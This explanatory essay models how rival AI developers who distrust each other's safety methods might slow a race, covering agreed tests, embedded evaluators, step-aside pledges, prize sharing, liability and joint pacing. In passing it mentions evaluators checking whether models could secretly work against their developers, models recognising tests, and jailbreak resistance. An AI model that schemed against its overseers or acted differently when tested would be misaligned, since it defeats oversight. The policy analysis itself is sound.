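A company doesn't have a single estimate of relative trust, because the people in it disagree. Even the signers of the July statement wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

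In September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released its most capable model days earlier. His statement could be a sincere warning from someone who can't set the company's pace alone, or a way for OpenAI to appear careful while carrying on. Either way, it was awkward for him to admit this about OpenAI's own product while the company was seeking customers and investors.

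Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned that week. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that neither was acting responsibly. Because he gave up his job, his warning is harder to dismiss as marketing than Anthropic's essays, but it is better evidence of what he believed than of whether he was right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. But he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

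## What could slow a race between developers who distrust each other's methods

Developers who agree that a race should slow down may need different reasons to slow down. An altruistic developer needs a reason to trust its rival's method more, while a profit-driven firm needs a share of its rival's success or a penalty for causing harm. Either may hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

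| Remedy | What it changes | Altruists | Profit-driven firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods and agreed tests | Relative trust (q) | Strong effect | Little effect, since they still want to win |
| A promise to step aside | Who competes | Can work if binding | No effect, since losing earns them nothing |
| Sharing the prize | The gap between winning and losing | Little effect | Strong effect |
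| Liability | The cost of an unsafe deployment | Works mainly by restraining their rivals | Strong effect |
| Pacing together | What each expects the other to do | Can work | Can work if the danger is large enough |

The calculations below are original unless the text credits them to a source.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

Two altruists could share their methods and agree that whoever builds the first very powerful system will use the method that does better in an independent test. Winning the race would no longer decide which method is used, so neither would have a reason to hurry.

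Suppose each developer gives its own method an 80% chance of working and the other's 40%, so q is 0.5. The test is right about each method 80% of the time, and the developers toss a coin to choose between the methods if both pass or both fail. Each then expects a 77% chance of success. That is slightly less than the 80% it would expect from building alone with its own method, but far more than the 48% it expects from the smooth race. Even a test no better than a coin toss would give each of them 60%, because neither would cut corners to win.

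This assumes that the winner could apply the loser's method as well as the loser could. A method that depends on its inventors' experience would be harder to hand over, so the inventors might have to work for the winner.

The developers also have to accept the test before they see the results. The table shows one developer's relative trust after each possible result, depending on how reliable it considers the test.

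| Result | Relative trust if the test is 80% reliable | Relative trust if the test is 55% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Own method passes, rival's fails | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Own method fails, rival's passes | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| Both pass | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Both fail | 0.29 | 0.46 |

If both developers consider the test 80% reliable and only one method passes, the developer whose method failed will prefer its rival's, and the race will end because both want the same method to win. But after seeing the result, the developer whose method failed might decide that the test was only 55% reliable. It would then still prefer its own method, while its rival's trust in that method would have dropped to 0.15. If the rival was behind by 0.2 in the known-capability race, the care taken by the leader, whose method failed, would fall from 0.4 to about 0.24. A commitment made before the test avoids this, because neither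 developer yet knows whose method will pass.

Separate tests can be worse than no test. Suppose each developer trusts only its own test, and each method passes its developer's test but fails the rival's. Relative trust then falls to 0.15 on both sides, and the risk from haste in the smooth race rises from 20% to 30%.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models*, Claude models did well at putting higher-priority instructions first, but did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them but also made more things up. The exercise wasn't meant to rank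 the companies, and each could find support in the results for its own approach.

An agreed test does less to restrain a profit-driven firm, which wants to win no matter which method it uses. But if the firm adopts a method that its altruistic rival trusts, the rival has less reason to hurry. In the smooth race, raising the rival's trust in the firm's method from 0.5 to 1 lowers the risk from 27% to 19%.

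### Outside evaluators inside companies

A developer can't raise a rival's trust much by announcing that its method works. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a statement of good intentions is informative only if it reliably goes with good behaviour, and asks how easily a company could send the same signal without changing what it does. A report by outsiders who have watched the training is harder to fake than a press release, which is one reason to want embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

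Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing only a finished model isn't enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

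Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

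Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic already runs a joint business group with Accenture, a consulting firm, and will pay for the firm's evaluation work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

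OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
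- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

These arrangements give outsiders less than Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that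 the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Even full access might do little for relative trust, because most of this work checks whether a company's safeguards operate as it claims. Those checks show how much care the company takes, while relative trust depends on how two methods compare when developers take equal care. METR works inside both companies, so it may be well placed to compare their methods, if its agreements let it publish a comparison.

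Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's stated safety claims. Rivals could help choose those claims, so that evaluators test what each rival doubts. For example, Anthropic could say in advance which finding about OpenAI's training would persuade it to slow down, and OpenAI could do the same about Anthropic's training.

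### Promising to step aside

A developer can also leave the race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

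It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way, but a copy of the Charter archived on 24 June still contained the promise.

In the known-capability race, such a promise could help a great deal. Suppose an altruist is 0.2 behind the leader and has a relative trust of 0.5 in the leader's method. If the altruist keeps racing, the leader can take a care level of only 0.4, which the altruist values at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the altruist withdraws for good, the leader can take full care, which the altruist values at 0.5. A profit-driven firm in the same position would get nothing either way, so it would have no reason to withdraw unless someone paid it.

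But once the leader has slowed down to take full care, the altruist could re-enter the race with a care level just under 0.8 and win. By its own estimate this is worth almost 0.8, better than the 0.5 it gets by keeping its promise. A leader that foresees this won't slow down. The altruist therefore has to make its withdrawal hard to reverse, perhaps by transferring its researchers and computing power to the leader. The Charter's promise to assist as well as to stop could do this.

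A leader that wants to step aside faces the same problem. In the earlier example, an altruistic leader with a lead of 0.2 and a relative trust of 0.5 expected 0.4 from binding itself to full care and losing to a profit-driven firm, but only 0.2 from winning. Without the binding commitment, the leader could wait until the firm had chosen a care level just under 0.8, then reduce its own care to just under 1 and win. The leader would estimate the value of this outcome at almost 1, so the firm would expect the move and take less care from the start.

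OpenAI's promise covered only safety-conscious rivals, and an altruistic leader has less to gain by stepping aside for such a rival. If the rival is also an altruist with a relative trust of 0.5, the leader can choose a care level of 0.4 and still win. Winning and stepping aside are then both worth 0.4. Stepping aside is much more attractive when the lead is small. With a lead of 0.05, winning is worth 0.1 and stepping aside is worth 0.475, although this model exaggerates how careless developers become when they are nearly level.

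The Charter also let OpenAI decide which projects were value-aligned and safety-conscious. A developer that distrusts every other method could sincerely conclude that none of its rivals qualified. The promise would be harder to evade if an outside judge, chosen in advance, decided which projects qualified.

### Sharing the prize and paying for damage

Profit-driven firms respond to money, and Tan calculates how much would be needed to eliminate the suicide region, where players deploy at an expected loss. In the earlier example, the system had a 90% chance of being safe, deployment cost 9, and each player would lose 900 in a catastrophe. Each player wanted to deploy first once the prize exceeded 10, but a planner acting for both would wait until it exceeded 210.

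One remedy is to charge an extra penalty only to the player that deploys an unsafe system. Tan finds that players wait as long as the planner would when this penalty is at least twice one player's loss from a catastrophe, which makes the minimum 1,800 here. Nobody could collect the penalty after a true catastrophe, so developers would deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate.

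Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. In the example, a deposit of 300 would raise the prize at which players want to go first from 10 to about 43. In the formula, developers lose the deposit only if their system is unsafe, but under the proposed rule, anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it. The two are equivalent only if the certificate is a perfect guide to safety.

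The other remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. Tan's formula for the necessary share is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

where π is the chance that the system is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I is the cost of deploying. In the example this gives 90/189, or about 48%. The loser would have to receive almost as much as the winner.

#### Getting firms to sign

The windfall clause in the model of Bova and colleagues is one way to share the prize. Firms promise a share τ of the prize to good causes, and d measures how much worse they find the money going to those causes than keeping it, from 0 (equally good) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

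(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose enmity is 1, the lead is 0.2 and d is 0.4. If firms promise to donate half the prize, enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's care rises from 0.2 to 0.32. If they promise 87%, the leader can take full care. The leader then gives away most of the prize, but it values the outcome at 0.65 instead of 0.2 because it no longer risks losing everything. The trailing firm also gains, since it values the donations at 0.52 and would otherwise get nothing.

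Bova and colleagues study a clause that commits the winning firm to give up profits, and find that firms gain most from signing it when the race is most dangerous. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. But any one firm can therefore block it. The winner might also break its promise if its AI made it powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

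#### Why money does less to restrain altruists

A windfall clause leaves a pure altruist's choices unchanged, but it would have some effect on a developer with mixed motives. In the earlier example of two developers that half trusted each other's methods and gave half their weight to profit, a clause that removed the profit motive would lower the risk caused by haste from 27% to 20%, and the remaining 20% would be due to distrust.

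Liability can deter an altruist, but the required deposit grows with the size of the catastrophe it fears. In Tan's example, a deposit of 360 removes a profit-driven player's incentive to go first for a prize of 50, whatever a catastrophe would cost. An altruist that thinks its rival has only an 80% chance of success would go first even for no prize. Stopping it takes a deposit of 810 if a catastrophe costs 900, and 8,910 if a catastrophe costs 9,000. The altruist may also not see a forfeited deposit as a loss, since the regulator could spend the money on something useful.

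Liability does more to slow the race when it restrains the altruistic developer's rivals. In the earlier example, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 1,000 from a catastrophe, an altruistic developer that thinks its rival is 80% likely to deploy expects to gain 69 by deploying too. If liability lowers that probability to 20%, the developer expects to lose 51 by deploying.

#### Sharing knowledge instead of money

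*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft about competition between states, explains why paying a trailing rival to stay out of the race can fail. If the leader pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead for the rival to catch up. Sharing discoveries with the rival avoids this problem because the rival stays close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

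The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the precedent for one model of how a deal could prevent a race. Under the treaty, states with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology with states that agree not to seek the weapons. In the model, when the rewards for winning are high, such a deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. It can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

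An altruistic leader could share its alignment research so that its rival could inspect the method. But if the research also makes the rival more capable, it shrinks the lead, which reduces the leader's care. If sharing halves a lead of 0.2, the rival's relative trust must rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to keep the leader's care at 0.4. The best research to share is therefore research that improves safety without improving capability.

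### Slowing down together

The remedies so far change what a developer gets from winning or losing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without such a change or government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is full speed. Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research sets a threshold that advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. While the leading firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters happen, called the hazard, rises or stays the same as the leader gets further above the threshold. Pausing removes the danger only once safety research catches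 up with the capability already built.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research advances at half the firms' full speed. If both firms slow down to match safety research, each one's profit growth falls from 1 to 0.5, so slowing together is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of more than 0.5. If only one firm slows down, its profit growth falls from 1 to 0 because its rival keeps advancing at full speed, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

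| Hazard | In general | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race, but not pace permanently |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two cutoffs | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pace, but not race whatever happens |

If the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, the model uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In the table's equilibria, firms respond only to current capabilities and the safety threshold.

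In the middle region, the firms face an assurance game. With a hazard of 0.9 and the illustration's discount rate of 3, a firm starting at the threshold values pacing together at 0.40 and racing together at 0.34, relative to its current profit. But if its rival races regardless, slowing down first is worth slightly less than racing from the start. Both firms can therefore end up racing even though they would prefer to pace together.

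In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader holds back if it is close enough to the threshold, giving up its advantage in return for a safe future. If it is far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting for safety research, so it keeps racing. Firms can therefore agree to pace more easily before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

In this illustration, the hazard must be high to make profit-driven firms pace. If time is measured in years, the profits of two racing firms grow about 2.7-fold a year, and a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year. If safety research runs at 0.9 of full speed, pacing slows growth much less, and a lower hazard of 0.1, or about a 10% chance of disaster a year, is enough to make pacing possible. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety research, a higher hazard and greater patience make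 pacing easier, or at least no harder.

#### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can see how capable the other is. They then suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. During that time, a firm can break the agreement and build a lead before its rival responds.

Between the two cutoffs, an agreement to pace can last only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff no delay is short enough, and above the upper cutoff any delay is. In the illustration, if the hazard is constant above the threshold and time is measured in years, the formula gives a maximum delay of about seven months for a hazard of 0.9 and about one month for a hazard of 0.6.

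Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example. Shortening the delay is different from raising relative trust, because a profit-driven firm needs to know that its rival has slowed down but doesn't need to believe that the rival's method works.

#### When each firm thinks its own system is safer

Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they counted the losses to society. That should help altruists, who care about everything a disaster would destroy. But the model assumes that the hazard is the same whichever firm is ahead, and altruists who distrust each other's methods would reject that assumption. The argument that follows is based on the model but has not been proved.

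Suppose each firm thinks the hazard is 0.4 when it is ahead and 1.2 when its rival is. If both accepted the average, 0.8, they could agree to pace together. But a firm that breaks the agreement with a brief head start expects to stay ahead, so it counts only the 0.4. It values racing at about 0.42 and pacing at 0.40, so both firms want to break the agreement. Each firm's confidence in its own method creates this incentive, whatever it thinks of its rival's method.

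Distrust of the rival makes an existing race harder to stop. If the leader pauses, its rival may get ahead, and the leader expects the hazard to triple if that happens. It may therefore keep racing at hazard levels at which a firm in the original model would slow down even if its rival did not.

Counting the losses to society works against both effects. An altruistic developer might pace at a hazard of 0.4, because it counts society's losses in a disaster as well as its own lost profits, and society's are far larger. Pacing is also easier if either firm's system could cause the disaster, whoever is ahead, because a firm that broke the agreement would provoke its rival into building a system that the first firm considers very dangerous. So agreements to pace can survive distrust, but they are most fragile when each developer is very confident in its own method and expects the leading system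 to neutralise the other.

### Cartels, outsiders and cheating

An agreement between competitors to slow down may also serve their commercial interests. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. They can't test this concern with their model because they treat development as free, which means firms save no money by slowing down.

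In the money contest described earlier, two profit-driven firms competing for a prize of 10 each spend 2.5 and expect a net gain of 2.5. If they agreed to spend almost nothing, each would expect to gain nearly 5, so firms could have a large commercial motive to slow down even if there were no danger. Their enthusiasm for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that they fear a disaster. An agreement would look less like a cartel if it limited only dangerous training, left prices and ordinary products alone, and let new firms join on the same terms.

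Competitors outside an agreement to slow down limit how long it can last. If its members develop at half of full speed and are half a year ahead of an outsider racing at full speed, the outsider catches up after a year. That year may still be valuable for safety research. But altruists who distrust the outsider's method might start racing again well before it catches up, and if other members expect this, the agreement could collapse even sooner. Requiring everyone to sign avoids this problem but gives the most reluctant developer a veto.

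Cheating is hard to rule out while companies control what evaluators see. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and that information they consider trade secrets can be relevant to assessing a model's risks. Liability has the same weakness, because a regulator can't penalize a company for deploying without a certificate unless someone can check both the system and the certificate.

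Accurate monitoring can also increase the risk late in a race. Tan expects it to calm developers while it shows that no rival is close to deployment. But when it shows that the leader is nearly ready, a trailing developer may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing to prevent this, which could work for a profit-driven firm. An altruist might rush because it expects the leader's method to fail, and a share of the prize wouldn't reassure it. It would need convincing evidence that the leader's method is safe, and the two developers would have to agree on a test early enough to run it.
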